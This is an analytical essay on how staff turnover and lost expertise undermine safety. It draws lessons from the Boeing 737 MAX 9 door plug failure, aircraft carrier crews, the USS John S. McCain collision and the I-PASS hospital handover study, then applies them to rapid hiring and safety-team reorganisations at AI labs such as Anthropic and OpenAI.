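The fuselage arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, on 31 August 2023 with the plug bolted in place. The NTSB pieced together what happened next from production records, messages, photographs and interviews:

1. On 1 September, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. One of Spirit's own suppliers had installed them, so Spirit had to put them right.
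2. On 6 September, a Spirit contractor signed off the rivets as replaced, but a Boeing inspector found that they had only a new coat of paint. The contractor said he had confused the plane with another one. Spirit then argued that the rivets were acceptable, and Boeing disagreed.
3. By 17 September, it was clear that Spirit needed the plug open, a job reserved for Boeing's door team. A supervisor found that nobody who could do it was at work that day and decided to wait. An entry in the factory's message log noted that any removal "needs to [be] written first".
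4. On the morning of 18 September, the door manager asked a team lead to open a "mid door", then told him it was probably a plug. The lead replied that a plug needed special tools. He told investigators that he didn't have them and had never opened one. Somebody had opened the plug by 11 a.m., without creating the required record.
5. On the evening of 19 September, somebody closed it, at a time when none of the door team was on duty. A photograph sent by text at about 6:39 p.m. shows the plug shut, with no bolts in the three places visible.
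6. On 20 September, an inspector signed off the job that had included the rivet repair. Wall panels already covered the plug.

None of the staff who gave statements or interviews said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. Boeing kept security video for only 30 days, so no footage survived. A Boeing executive told reporters in June 2024 that the crew that moves finished planes had closed the plug, but later agreed that the interviews did not establish this.

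### A check that depended on a record

Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever someone disturbed a part that had already passed inspection. The record cancelled the earlier approval, listed the steps for restoring the part and specified who had to sign off each one. It also kept the larger job open, because the factory's software did not allow a final signature until staff had cleared every linked task.

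Without a removal record, the software did not show that anyone had touched the plug. The inspector working on 20 September told the NTSB that she had checked the signatures for the rivet work but had not looked at the plane. Because the record was missing, there was no instruction to refit the bolts or to inspect them. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, called this reliance on one person's paperwork "a single point of failure" (Michigan Public, 2025).

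A made-up example shows how much damage missing records can do. If mechanics leave out the bolts in 1% of recorded openings, and inspectors miss 10% of those mistakes, one recorded opening in 1,000 ends with a plane leaving the factory without its bolts. Now suppose that 5% of openings have no record, and that mechanics forget the bolts in half of these, because people who don't know the job are more likely both to skip the record and to forget the bolts. Nobody inspects the unrecorded work, so 2.5% of all openings end with missing bolts this way, about 26 times as many as through recorded openings.

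The factory had two other chances to catch the mistake. The first was a repeat inspection around the plug after the rivets were fixed, which would have included a check for open holes. But staff had marked the original inspection as partly done without specifying which steps to repeat. The second was the photograph, but the people texting were discussing how to put the cabin interior back, and apparently none of them realised that the empty bolt holes mattered.

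An AI lab's safety testing could have the same weakness. If a colleague reviews a change to a test only when the engineer logs it, an unlogged change gets no review. The lab could catch changes an engineer forgot to log by rechecking a random sample of tests or automatically comparing each test's settings with the approved version.

### One expert on a team of 24

Investigators found that only one of the door team's 24 members had experience removing a plug. The Spokesman-Review quotes him as saying he was "the only one that can work on all the doors". He had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years and was on leave on both 18 and 19 September. His temporary absence was as disruptive as a departure, as in the software teams that Robillard and colleagues studied.

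The NTSB interviewed four other door team members, each with 18 to 23 months' experience of 737 doors. None had ever opened a plug. One had been at Boeing for 15 years, so a count of long-serving employees would have included him. Business Insider, citing interview transcripts, reports that the expert's stand-in was a trainee with 17 months at the company, whose only previous jobs were in fast food. There is no evidence that the trainee opened the plug.

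New door staff learned by shadowing a colleague for a few months. Boeing had no list of tasks they had to master, no grading and no record of what each person had practised. Shadowing can work for jobs that come up on every plane, but plugs arrived from Spirit fully installed and rarely needed opening. There are records of plug openings on only six planes at Renton from the start of 2022 until the accident plane reached the factory about 20 months later.

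Even if managers had shared those jobs equally among the 24 team members, each person would have done one about every seven years. A mechanic with two years' experience would probably never have had a turn. But managers usually gave the work to the expert, who had shown only one or two colleagues how to do it. Low turnover would not have spread the skill much unless managers also rotated the work.

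The expert's knowledge was not especially hard to write down. He told the NTSB that he had taught himself the procedure from a technical document. Most of what he knew was what Collins calls relational knowledge, and Boeing could have passed it on with a few planned lessons.

### How Boeing's workforce changed

Before 2018, Boeing built 737s at a rate of about 52 a month. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, it cut production and stopped replacing people who left. It then lost more employees because of the pandemic, especially those old enough to retire. At the lowest point, the factory was building fewer than ten planes a month. Flying's *NTSB Grills Boeing Over Max 9 Door Plug Loss* reports testimony that low morale also contributed to the turnover.

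Boeing began hiring heavily in 2022 to rebuild production, which had reached about 30 to 38 planes a month by the time of the accident. Recruits had traditionally come from suppliers, airlines, repair shops or military bases, but many of the new ones had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that 25% to 30% of employees had more than ten years' experience after the accident, compared with about 50% a decade earlier. On those figures, the chance that two randomly chosen colleagues both had that much experience fell from 25% to between 6% and 9%.

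By early 2023, experienced workers were reporting that newer ones needed more training. Boeing's head of quality knew of no formal assessment of the risks of such a large workforce change. The company reviewed its readiness whenever it wanted to build planes faster, but that review focused on whether it had enough parts and people.

Boeing had lost many of its experienced people and then hired replacements, while still building fewer planes than before 2018. Its case resembles a lab with heavy departures more than one that doubles in size and keeps its veterans.

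### Lost experience or bad management

The NTSB gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide enough training, guidance and oversight for staff to follow the removal process reliably. It lists turnover among the barriers that failed, but also argues that a fairly inexperienced workforce "can still meet quality and safety standards" with all three. On this view, turnover was a risk that Boeing could have managed.

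There is good evidence that the removal process would have caused trouble anyway. Boeing revised the instructions 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and the NTSB found compliance problems going back at least ten years, when the workforce was much more experienced. By 2023 the instructions ran to more than 50 pages and contained more exceptions than reasons to create a record. One executive explained that Boeing added a clarification whenever staff failed to follow them, which gradually made the document more complicated. As a result, people needed experience to use the written instructions.

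The problem also extended beyond one factory. From 2018 to 2023, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recorded 16 compliance issues involving the removal instructions, and only eight came from the 737 line. Employees complained about the process too, and Boeing sent 12 alerts about it in four years, including a reminder to all employees eight weeks before someone opened the plug.

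Ignorance of the rule also seems an unlikely explanation for the missing record. All five door team members the NTSB interviewed had created removal records before. Even the least experienced understood that removing hardware generally required one, and the need for one had come up in the message log the previous day. The person who opened the plug may have been in a hurry, expected someone else to create the record, or misread the exceptions. Because investigators never identified that person, they could not say whether better training would have helped.

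The main evidence that experience mattered is the expert's statement that he created a record when he opened a plug. Boeing also searched its records and found 62 openings or removals of plugs since 2018, across 28 planes, but this count can't show how often people opened plugs without creating a record. After the accident, inspectors found all the bolts in place on 169 other MAX 9s, which suggests that leaving them out was rare.

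These figures can't show whether hiring made violations more common. The FAA normally destroyed records of closed violations after five years, so there is no long data series covering the years before and after Boeing's workforce changed.

Some workers blamed pressure. PBS reports that factory staff felt pushed to work too fast and had to do jobs they weren't qualified for. A door team member complained of being put in "uncharted waters", according to interview documents described by Fortune (2024). The NTSB's summary is milder, saying that most of those who mentioned pressure did not think it excessive and none said that anyone had forced them to work beyond their abilities. The NTSB planned to survey Boeing's safety culture to get a broader picture, but cancelled after a seven-week strike because it judged that the answers would no longer reflect conditions in 2023.

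An experienced but badly managed workforce would probably have skipped some removal records, as Boeing's staff had done for years. It might also have left the bolts out of this plug, because someone on the evening shift pushed it shut after the door team had gone home, and the team's skill could not have prevented that. But if the expert had not been on holiday on 18 September, or if more people had shared his knowledge, someone would probably have created a record, and the evening staff would then have had instructions to follow.

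The accident therefore supports the claim that loss of experience is most dangerous where a rare task depends on one person and the later checks depend on that person's paperwork. This is narrower than the claim that rapid hiring makes errors more likely. Michael Graham, an NTSB board member, doubted in his own statement that Boeing's systems would have prevented a similar accident even if staff had recorded this removal and refitted the bolts.

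### What Boeing and the regulator changed

The FAA grounded the affected planes for inspection the day after the accident. It also had failings of its own to address. In the year to September 2023, its audits at Renton had produced 68 alleged violations, none of which cited the removal instructions, although inspectors knew about the history of problems. The FAA has since put more inspectors on site and started hiring at least 15 more. Boeing made many changes at once:

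| Weakness in 2023 | Boeing's change |
|---|---|
| Long, confusing removal instructions | Revised instructions and extra training; only staff who have completed it can start a removal record |
| Informal training on the job | New door staff watch each listed task, do it with help, then do it ten times under supervision |
| No inspection of the plug without a record | Bolt inspections on every new plane with plugs |
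| Unfinished work following planes down the line | Planes stay in position until key work is complete, unless Boeing has assessed the risk and planned for it |
| Missing bolts easy to overlook | A redesigned plug, not yet certified in mid-2025, with bolts on lanyards and devices that block the wall panels unless engaged |

The bolt inspections and the redesigned plug are probably the most reliable of these changes, because they work even if somebody forgets to create the record. Restricting who can create a record might backfire, since an untrained worker who opens a part must now find a colleague to record it. The training rule is hard to meet for rare jobs. At the rate of plug openings in 2022 and 2023, a trainee who did every one would need nearly three years to complete ten, so Boeing would have to provide practice outside normal production.

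Boeing also agreed with the FAA to track six warning signs, including the share of its commercial aircraft staff who are proficient in their jobs. For each important safety task, an AI lab could similarly count how many people have done it recently and how many of them are at work on a given day. These counts would show when a task depends on one expert, which the share of newcomers across the company would not.

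After the accident, the FAA capped production at 38 MAX jets a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after what Yamat and Funk (2025) describe as extensive reviews of the production lines. In May 2026, Boeing announced a further increase to 47, according to the Miami Herald's *Boeing raises 737 production to 47 per month after FAA consultation*. That is still below the pre-2018 rate, but the factory is expanding again, which will test whether its new training and inspections can keep up.

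## Aircraft carriers and hospital handovers: staying reliable when people change

Boeing's safeguards failed after the company lost many of its experienced people. US aircraft carriers lose experienced people continually because the Navy reassigns them every few years, yet carrier flight decks have a reputation for reliability. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that about half of a carrier's officers left each year and almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months. At a steady rate, that is about 30% of the crew a year.

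The share of newcomers among the officers was therefore the same as in a lab that doubles in a year without losing anyone, but the ship had also lost veterans. Many officers were also new to their specific jobs, because the Navy trains generalists. The crew was very young, and a senior officer joked that half of them had "never seen an airplane close-up". Yet carriers were not constantly losing aircraft, which suggests that turnover does not always erode safety.

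### How a flight deck absorbs newcomers

Rochlin and colleagues found that the Navy's written guidance covered individual tasks and banned actions that had gone wrong before, but rarely explained how to make the whole system run smoothly. Good manuals are therefore not the main explanation for the carriers' reliability. The carrier Carl Vinson tried to introduce a computer system that would have required staff to enter almost everything they knew about running the ship. The researchers considered this close to impossible without a special effort to collect the information.

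Most of the knowledge passed from person to person instead. Chief petty officers, who are senior enlisted specialists, had often spent years in one field and moved between similar ships. Many officers had served on other carriers, though in different jobs. The Navy also replaced people a few at a time, even during deployments, so there were always others aboard who knew the ship. Everyone but the most junior taught someone else while learning their own job, and the researchers compared the ship to "one gigantic school".

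Before each deployment, the crew trained in a period called a workup. They practised for many weeks with individual aircraft, then for many more as the deck grew more crowded. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Sailors faced no penalty for being wrong and often received public congratulations for being right. Airline first officers, by contrast, often struggle to challenge a captain.

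Several people also checked each important step. When a jet lands on a carrier, its tailhook catches a cable connected to machinery that absorbs the pull. Operators had to set four of these machines for the weight and speed of each aircraft. Too heavy a setting could tear the hook off, and too light a setting could let the jet roll off the deck. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship might listen as the settings were read out.

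By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had completed 250,000 of these landings with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a wrong setting. With zero losses, the upper 95% limit on the loss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of landings, or about one loss in 83,000. But crews did not record wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so turnover could have caused many more mistakes that the other listeners caught.

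Rochlin and colleagues attributed some of the carriers' reliability to turnover. New officers questioned old habits while chiefs defended them, which helped prevent complacency, and people took lessons from ship to ship. This fits Katz's finding that long-established research groups become isolated. But Rochlin and colleagues also noted that improvements often disappeared when the person who had made them left.

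### What the carrier study can't show

The researchers, none of them from the Navy, followed the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise through training and across the Pacific, under four captains in total. One researcher also watched the first sea trials of a third carrier. The team observed operations and talked to people of all ranks, but they did not compare error rates between ships with more and less turnover, and they called their conclusions preliminary.

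The team had also chosen organisations already known for doing dangerous work with very few failures. Such a study can show that high turnover and safety are compatible, but not how often organisations manage to combine them. Only one of the three organisations had achieved its record with high turnover. The other two, air traffic control and the management of an electricity grid, emphasised long training and stable teams.

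Even on a carrier, the finding may apply only to part of the work. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that flight operations are one of many tasks for a crew that must also navigate, handle weapons and feed about six thousand people. The Enterprise had recently run aground near San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues thought an unusually demanding exercise might have contributed.

The nearest thing to a test came when the Navy shortened one carrier's workup by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise. They succeeded, but the referees had to adjust how they evaluated the ship, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. This is one case and rests on the observers' judgement, but it suggests that the carriers' reliability depended on having enough time to train.

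The willingness to speak up can also disappear quickly. APSF (2003), an anaesthesia safety newsletter, describes how the US submarine Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing boat after two crew members failed to question their commander, although their jobs required them to.

### The collision of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the captain noticed at about 5:19 a.m. that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the ship's speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to move speed control to the lee helm, the next position at the same console, but somebody accidentally moved the steering there too.

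The helmsman found that his wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering. The rudder had returned to the centre, so the ship began to drift left. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official investigation, explains how the crew's response made matters worse. The transfer had unlinked the two throttles, so when the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, which turned the ship further left. Sailors at a backup station in the stern then took over the steering and tested it by turning the rudder left.

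The ship crossed in front of the tanker about three minutes after the helmsman's report, and ten sailors died in the collision. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* shows that steering was available throughout. The crew were using a backup mode that let any station take control without the agreement of whoever had it.

Three of the people on the McCain's bridge were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which had a significantly different steering system and was under repair after running aground. Navy Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* (2017) identifies their roles. The McCain's records listed two of the three as qualified from the day they arrived. According to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, both people moving the controls had come from the Antietam, and both told investigators they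 had meant to transfer only speed control.

The loan resembles a reorganisation at a lab, with unfamiliar equipment as well as unfamiliar colleagues, but it can't be the whole explanation. The loaned sailors had been aboard for about three months, and the lee helmsman had passed the ship's own qualification, which did not require demonstrating a transfer of control. The helmsman belonged to the regular crew and had joined the Navy only that February.

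The deeper problem was that the crew had nobody to learn from. The steering system had entered service only in 2016, and the senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain it either, according to the NTSB findings reproduced in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*. The NTSB also blamed the design of the touch screens. Staff at an AI lab could likewise have nobody to teach them a new testing system, even if they have worked there for years.

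Other failures had little to do with unfamiliarity. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous day. The captain had rejected advice to bring in a specialist navigation team earlier. The Navy thinks that doing so would probably have prevented the collision. Senior officers did not challenge his decision to change the controls in heavy traffic, and nobody checked whether the steering had really failed. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the Navy had been assigning too few people to its ships.

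The McCain accident was one of four serious accidents in the same fleet that year. A Navy review quoted by Navy Times found that in all four, formal qualification "did not translate to proficiency". A researcher who had started with these ships instead of the carriers might have concluded that the Navy handled turnover badly.

### A better way to hand over patients

Hospitals face a smaller version of the same problem several times a day, when one doctor goes home and another takes over the patients. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a structured way of doing this among residents (doctors in specialist training) at nine children's hospital programmes in the US and Canada. Its name, I-PASS, lists what each handover should cover:

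- **I**llness severity: how sick the patient is.
- **P**atient summary: what has happened so far and the current plan.
- **A**ction list: what the next doctor needs to do.
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong and how to respond.
- **S**ynthesis by receiver: the next doctor repeats the main points back.

The list was one of seven parts. Residents also attended a two-hour workshop, did an hour of role-play and completed a computer module. Senior doctors learned to teach the method, then watched real handovers and gave feedback using a standard form. A publicity campaign encouraged people to keep using the method. Because the hospitals introduced everything together, the study can't show which parts mattered.

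Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme and then counted for another six. The two counts covered the same months of the year. New residents usually start in the summer, so comparing a summer with a spring would have mixed up the effect of the programme with the effect of residents' inexperience.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
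| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Harm caused by errors | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm not caused by errors | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

The study covered 10,740 admissions. Handovers took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient. The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison hospitals, so some of the fall could reflect a general improvement, like the one in the untrained hospitals in the French surgical trial.

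Several details make that less likely to be the whole explanation. Handovers included more of the important information after the programme, and harm that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started, but the two doctors who classified each incident did not.

However, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, even though handovers had improved at all of them. One hospital had an especially large fall, from 54.0 errors per 100 admissions to 29.8. Without that hospital, the overall reduction would be about 17%, not 23%. Medication errors, which made up almost half of the total before the programme, did not fall significantly, whereas diagnostic errors fell by more than a third.

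A later programme extended I-PASS to 32 hospitals, with outside coaches and monthly reviews of the results. Handovers again improved and the rate of adverse events fell, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022).

I-PASS transfers knowledge about a patient to a doctor who already knows what a worrying blood pressure looks like. It does not teach medical skill. The study also did not compare doctors who knew each other with doctors who did not. For an AI lab, the closest equivalent is handing a training run or a half-finished safety test to another qualified engineer. The outgoing engineer could say how worrying an odd result is, what the team has already ruled out and what should make the next person stop the run, but this would not teach a new recruit to recognise an odd result.

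### When procedures can replace familiarity

These cases are too different for a strict comparison, but they suggest five conditions under which procedures can make up for much of the familiarity that new colleagues lack, as they do for airline pilots who have just met.

| Condition | Carrier flight decks | The McCain's bridge | I-PASS hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable tasks | Crews change a method only after a unit has shown that the new one works | Steering system introduced the year before | Similar handovers every day |
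| Frequent rehearsal | Weeks of practice before each deployment | No required practice in transferring control | Role-play, then daily use |
| Fast feedback | Listeners can correct a wrong setting before the jet lands | Mismatched throttles unnoticed for over a minute | Senior doctors watch and comment |
| Redundancy | Up to a dozen people hear each setting | Many people present, none properly trained for a steering failure | The receiver repeats the main points |
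| A core of veterans | Long-serving chiefs | Head of training did not understand the transfer | Senior doctors trained as coaches |

A fast-growing lab could meet some of these conditions with little effort. A structured handover takes minutes, and giving everyone the right to stop a test or a training run takes one announcement, although each stop may leave expensive computers idle. Most of the other conditions require time from experienced people.

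Suppose each newcomer needs five hours a week of a veteran's time for the first six months, and people arrive at a steady rate. In a crew of 100 that replaces 30 people a year, 15 are in their first six months and 70 are veterans with at least a year's service, so each veteran teaches for about one hour a week. In a lab that grows from 100 people to 200 in a year and loses nobody, 50 people are in their first six months at the end of the year, so each of the 100 veterans teaches for two and a half hours a week. If the lab triples, each veteran teaches for five hours. A carrier's officers have the same teaching load as veterans in the lab that doubles, but they can also rely on the chiefs.

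Redundancy also takes time, and it works only if the reviewers know different things or know enough. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, one error in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if 5% of errors involve something none of the three has learned, just over 5% get through, about 50 times as many. On the McCain, even the captain and his deputy lacked proper training for a steering failure, so extra people on the bridge added little protection. A lab that assigns three newcomers to review a safety test may have the same problem.

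Stable tasks and fast feedback are hard for a lab to arrange, however fast it grows. A carrier's crew handles eight to ten thousand landings in a deployment, and most of its mistakes are soon obvious. A lab releases only a few major models a year, each different from the last, and may never discover that a safety test was falsely reassuring.

Procedures that work this well also take years to develop. The US Navy had been operating carriers since 1922. Rochlin and colleagues estimated that the Soviet navy, which was then fitting out a large carrier, would need several workups of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and would probably lose lives in the process. This complicates proposals to run AI labs like nuclear plants, because a lab can copy another industry's rules much faster than it can train people to use them well.

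A lab could still borrow the idea of a workup. Before a newly formed team tests a new model, it could repeat the safety tests on an older model whose results are known, with a few faults planted in the test software. The team would find out within days which faults it had missed. Those days would be hard to find just before a release. Rochlin and colleagues warned that the Navy's "can-do" culture made officers reluctant to admit that a ship wasn't ready, and people at a lab racing its competitors may well share that reluctance.

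## How fast AI labs have grown and how often they have reorganised

Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, so at most 18% of its staff on the later date had been there 21 months earlier. It has absorbed newcomers much faster than an aircraft carrier, which replaces about 30% of its crew in a year and stays the same size.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes both numbers from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so its numbers are more trustworthy than most press estimates. In August 2026, for example, Fore (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had "more than 2,500 employees", which was true, but the filing's figure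 for five weeks later is more than twice as high.

Anthropic's revenue supports the higher headcount. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, which brings the total for the first nine months of 2026 to about $33 billion. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over twelve months. Dividing $33 billion by $6.6 million gives about 5,000 employees, and adding the missing quarter would raise the result a little.

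### Headcounts at OpenAI and Anthropic

Earlier figures come from journalists and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In late 2023, Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that OpenAI had doubled its staff in less than a year and that Anthropic had more than tripled its own. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, quotes Amodei on Anthropic's growth during 2024.

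| Company | Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Pasricha |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | November 2024 | About 950 | Amodei, in Contrary Research |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | Filing, in EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | Filing, in EconoTimes |

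There is no equally reliable recent figure for OpenAI. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group belong to much larger companies, whose total headcounts would be misleading, and xAI has no reliable headcount series. Fast hiring was common across the industry, though. Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, grew from 150 to 275 people in 2023, so at least 45% of its staff at the end of that period were new. The equivalent minimum was 51% at OpenAI and 72% at Anthropic.

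Contrary Research also reports that Anthropic had 1,097 employees in 2025, up 471% since 2022. That would mean about 192 employees in 2022, more than twice the 85 that Pasricha reported for the start of 2023. Headcount series like this one often mix sources that count different people, so they can't be used to calculate how long staff have been at a company.

Spending on staff is also a poor substitute for headcount figures. Anthropic's personnel expenses rose by 486% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $3.15 billion. The company linked the rise to headcount, but roughly $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion increase was stock-based pay, which costs a company more as its shares become more valuable.

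Anthropic's growth has slowed in percentage terms. It grew about 3.5-fold in 2023, threefold in 2024 and 2.7-fold a year from then until September 2026. But the number of people arriving has risen sharply. The company added about 640 people in 2024 and 4,360 in the next 21 months, or more than 200 a month, not counting any replacements for people who left. Meneely and colleagues found weak evidence associating a rising number of arrivals with more software failures at Cisco.

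Amodei seems to have seen the danger. According to Contrary Research, he said in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in under a year, and had then slowed its hiring to maintain quality. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said. The filing's figures show that the slowdown did not last. Anthropic may have concluded that it had learned to absorb newcomers, or that it could not serve its customers without them. The headcounts are consistent with either explanation.

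### How few people can have been there long

A company's past headcount is an upper limit on how many of its current employees have been there since then, and the actual number is lower if anyone has left. No exit rate for Anthropic is available, so the table uses three assumed rates. Its headcount for September 2025 is also an estimate, which assumes that the company grew by the same percentage each month from the end of 2024.

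| At Anthropic since | Employees then | Share of September 2026 staff if nobody left | If 10% of them left each year | If 20% left each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| End of 2024 | 940 | 18% | 15% | 12% |
| September 2025 | About 1,970 (estimate) | 37% | 33% | 30% |

With 10% annual exits, about two thirds of the staff would have joined within the past year. That is a larger share than the 55% that the newcomer-share formula gave for the hypothetical lab that doubles, or the carrier's officers' share of about half. Exits make little difference to these shares, because with hiring on this scale, newcomers would outnumber the old staff even if nobody left.

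Growth like this also limits how much veterans can teach. Suppose again that each newcomer needs five hours a week of a veteran's time for six months. On the same assumption of steady growth, Anthropic had about 2,070 people in their first six months at the end of September 2026, and at most 1,970 who had been there for at least a year. Each veteran would have to teach for just over five hours a week. That is possible, but it would take up about an eighth of a 40-hour week for people who also have to train and test models.

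These calculations cover the whole company, but safety depends mostly on the people who build, test and monitor models, and none of the published figures separates them from sales or support staff. Fried reports that Anthropic has nearly 2,000 customers who each pay it at least $1 million a year, so much of the growth is presumably in jobs that serve them. As a hypothetical example, if research, engineering and safety staff had grown from 500 to 1,500 while everyone else grew from 440 to 3,800, up to 33% of the technical staff could have been there at the end of 2024, compared with 12% of the others. The company-wide figure of 18% could therefore considerably understate experience among the staff most important to safety. It could also overstate it if the company has expanded its safety teams faster than its sales force.

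The filing does provide for continuity in Anthropic's leadership. The seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over only if enough of them leave. The founders have worked together since 2021 and should know each other well. But a founder is unlikely to be the one who notices that a test score looks wrong, and a group that has worked together this long risks the isolation that Katz described.

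Dependence on a few people is also a risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic's filing lists its chief executive's reputation among the threats to its business. Nolan also quotes a warning that Anthropic's models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its safety research. If so, headcounts understate the growth in work that experienced staff have to check.

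### Experience that moves between rivals

Many of the newcomers are experienced. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google lost two researchers within one week in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Amodei said in 2024 that Anthropic had focused on "senior hires from top companies" and on theoretical physicists who learn fast. These physicists may become excellent researchers, but at first they have no experience of training large models and don't know their colleagues.

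Some senior recruits also take jobs close to the models. *All at One Company*, a newsletter article, argues that people are giving up senior titles elsewhere to work directly on Claude, Anthropic's model, because influence at a frontier lab depends more on working closely with the technology than on the size of one's department. If so, their experience goes where it can help most, since a chief technology officer who joins as an ordinary engineer is more likely to see a strange training result than one who joins to manage other managers.

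Colleagues who move to the same lab can keep some of their familiarity with one another. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that two other researchers who had worked on AlphaFold, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic. If the three work together again, they bring their knowledge of one another as well as their skills, but a headcount would only show three new hires.

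Still, some skill probably doesn't carry over when a researcher changes labs, as seemed to be the case when heart surgeons operated at a second hospital. A researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic has to learn which of Anthropic's tests are unreliable and whom to ask about each, and Google loses someone who knew the same things about its own tests. If two labs exchange equally skilled people, the industry's total experience stays the same, but both labs can have less usable knowledge for a while.

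Concern about staff departures from Google DeepMind has been mainly commercial. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, asks whether the lab can stay at the front of AI development, noting that its models no longer top the rankings and that it releases them more slowly than its rivals. Slower releases could be a symptom of lost expertise, but they would also give the remaining staff more time to test each model, so a lab that falls behind its rivals isn't necessarily less safe.

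Nobody appears to have published sound exit rates for frontier AI labs. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of researchers who leave DeepMind go to Anthropic, but this doesn't show what share of DeepMind's researchers leave.

Some experienced staff stay at a lab only briefly. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises in Chinese a New York Magazine article about eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Coxon. He left because the next models frightened him. Others objected to military work, or thought they could study AI's effects on jobs better from outside. Such reasons make it harder to show that turnover causes mistakes, because a lab's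 carelessness may cause both.

Money could also affect who stays. Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers are putting pay before the company's mission, and Fore reports that Anthropic has changed its culture interviews for job candidates in response. Selecting people who already share a lab's standards is one way to protect what Collins calls collective knowledge, though it is easier to test in an interview whether candidates care about safety than whether they can recognise a badly designed test. The stock market listing in November 2026 adds the risk that the earliest employees will leave, because they usually hold the most shares and so can best afford to.

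### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams repeatedly, and the best-known changes fall into two clusters, in 2024 and 2026.

| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment, which researched how to control AI systems more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for human-level AI | OpenAI disbanded it as its head, Miles Brundage, left |
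| February 2026 | Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's mission to staff and the public | OpenAI disbanded it and made its head, Josh Achiam, chief futurist |
| July 2026 | Safety systems, which worked on making models safe and testing them | OpenAI placed it under a joint head of research and safety as its own head, Johannes Heidecke, left |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken it up, which OpenAI denies |

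The five changes in about 26 months involved different teams, so one person may have gone through only one of them. Some also matter more than others for tacit knowledge about testing models. Superalignment did long-term research, and Mission Alignment's work was closer to communication than to testing. The two changes in July 2026 affected the staff who decide whether a model is too dangerous to release and what protections it needs.

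Leike's departure did the most damage to OpenAI's reputation, because he wrote publicly that safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. OpenAI put co-founder John Schulman in charge of alignment research, but within three months he had also left for Anthropic. By the end of the summer, anyone at OpenAI who had learned to take alignment questions to Leike, and then to Schulman, had to find a third person to ask. Changes like these weaken transactive memory even if every researcher below the leaders stays.

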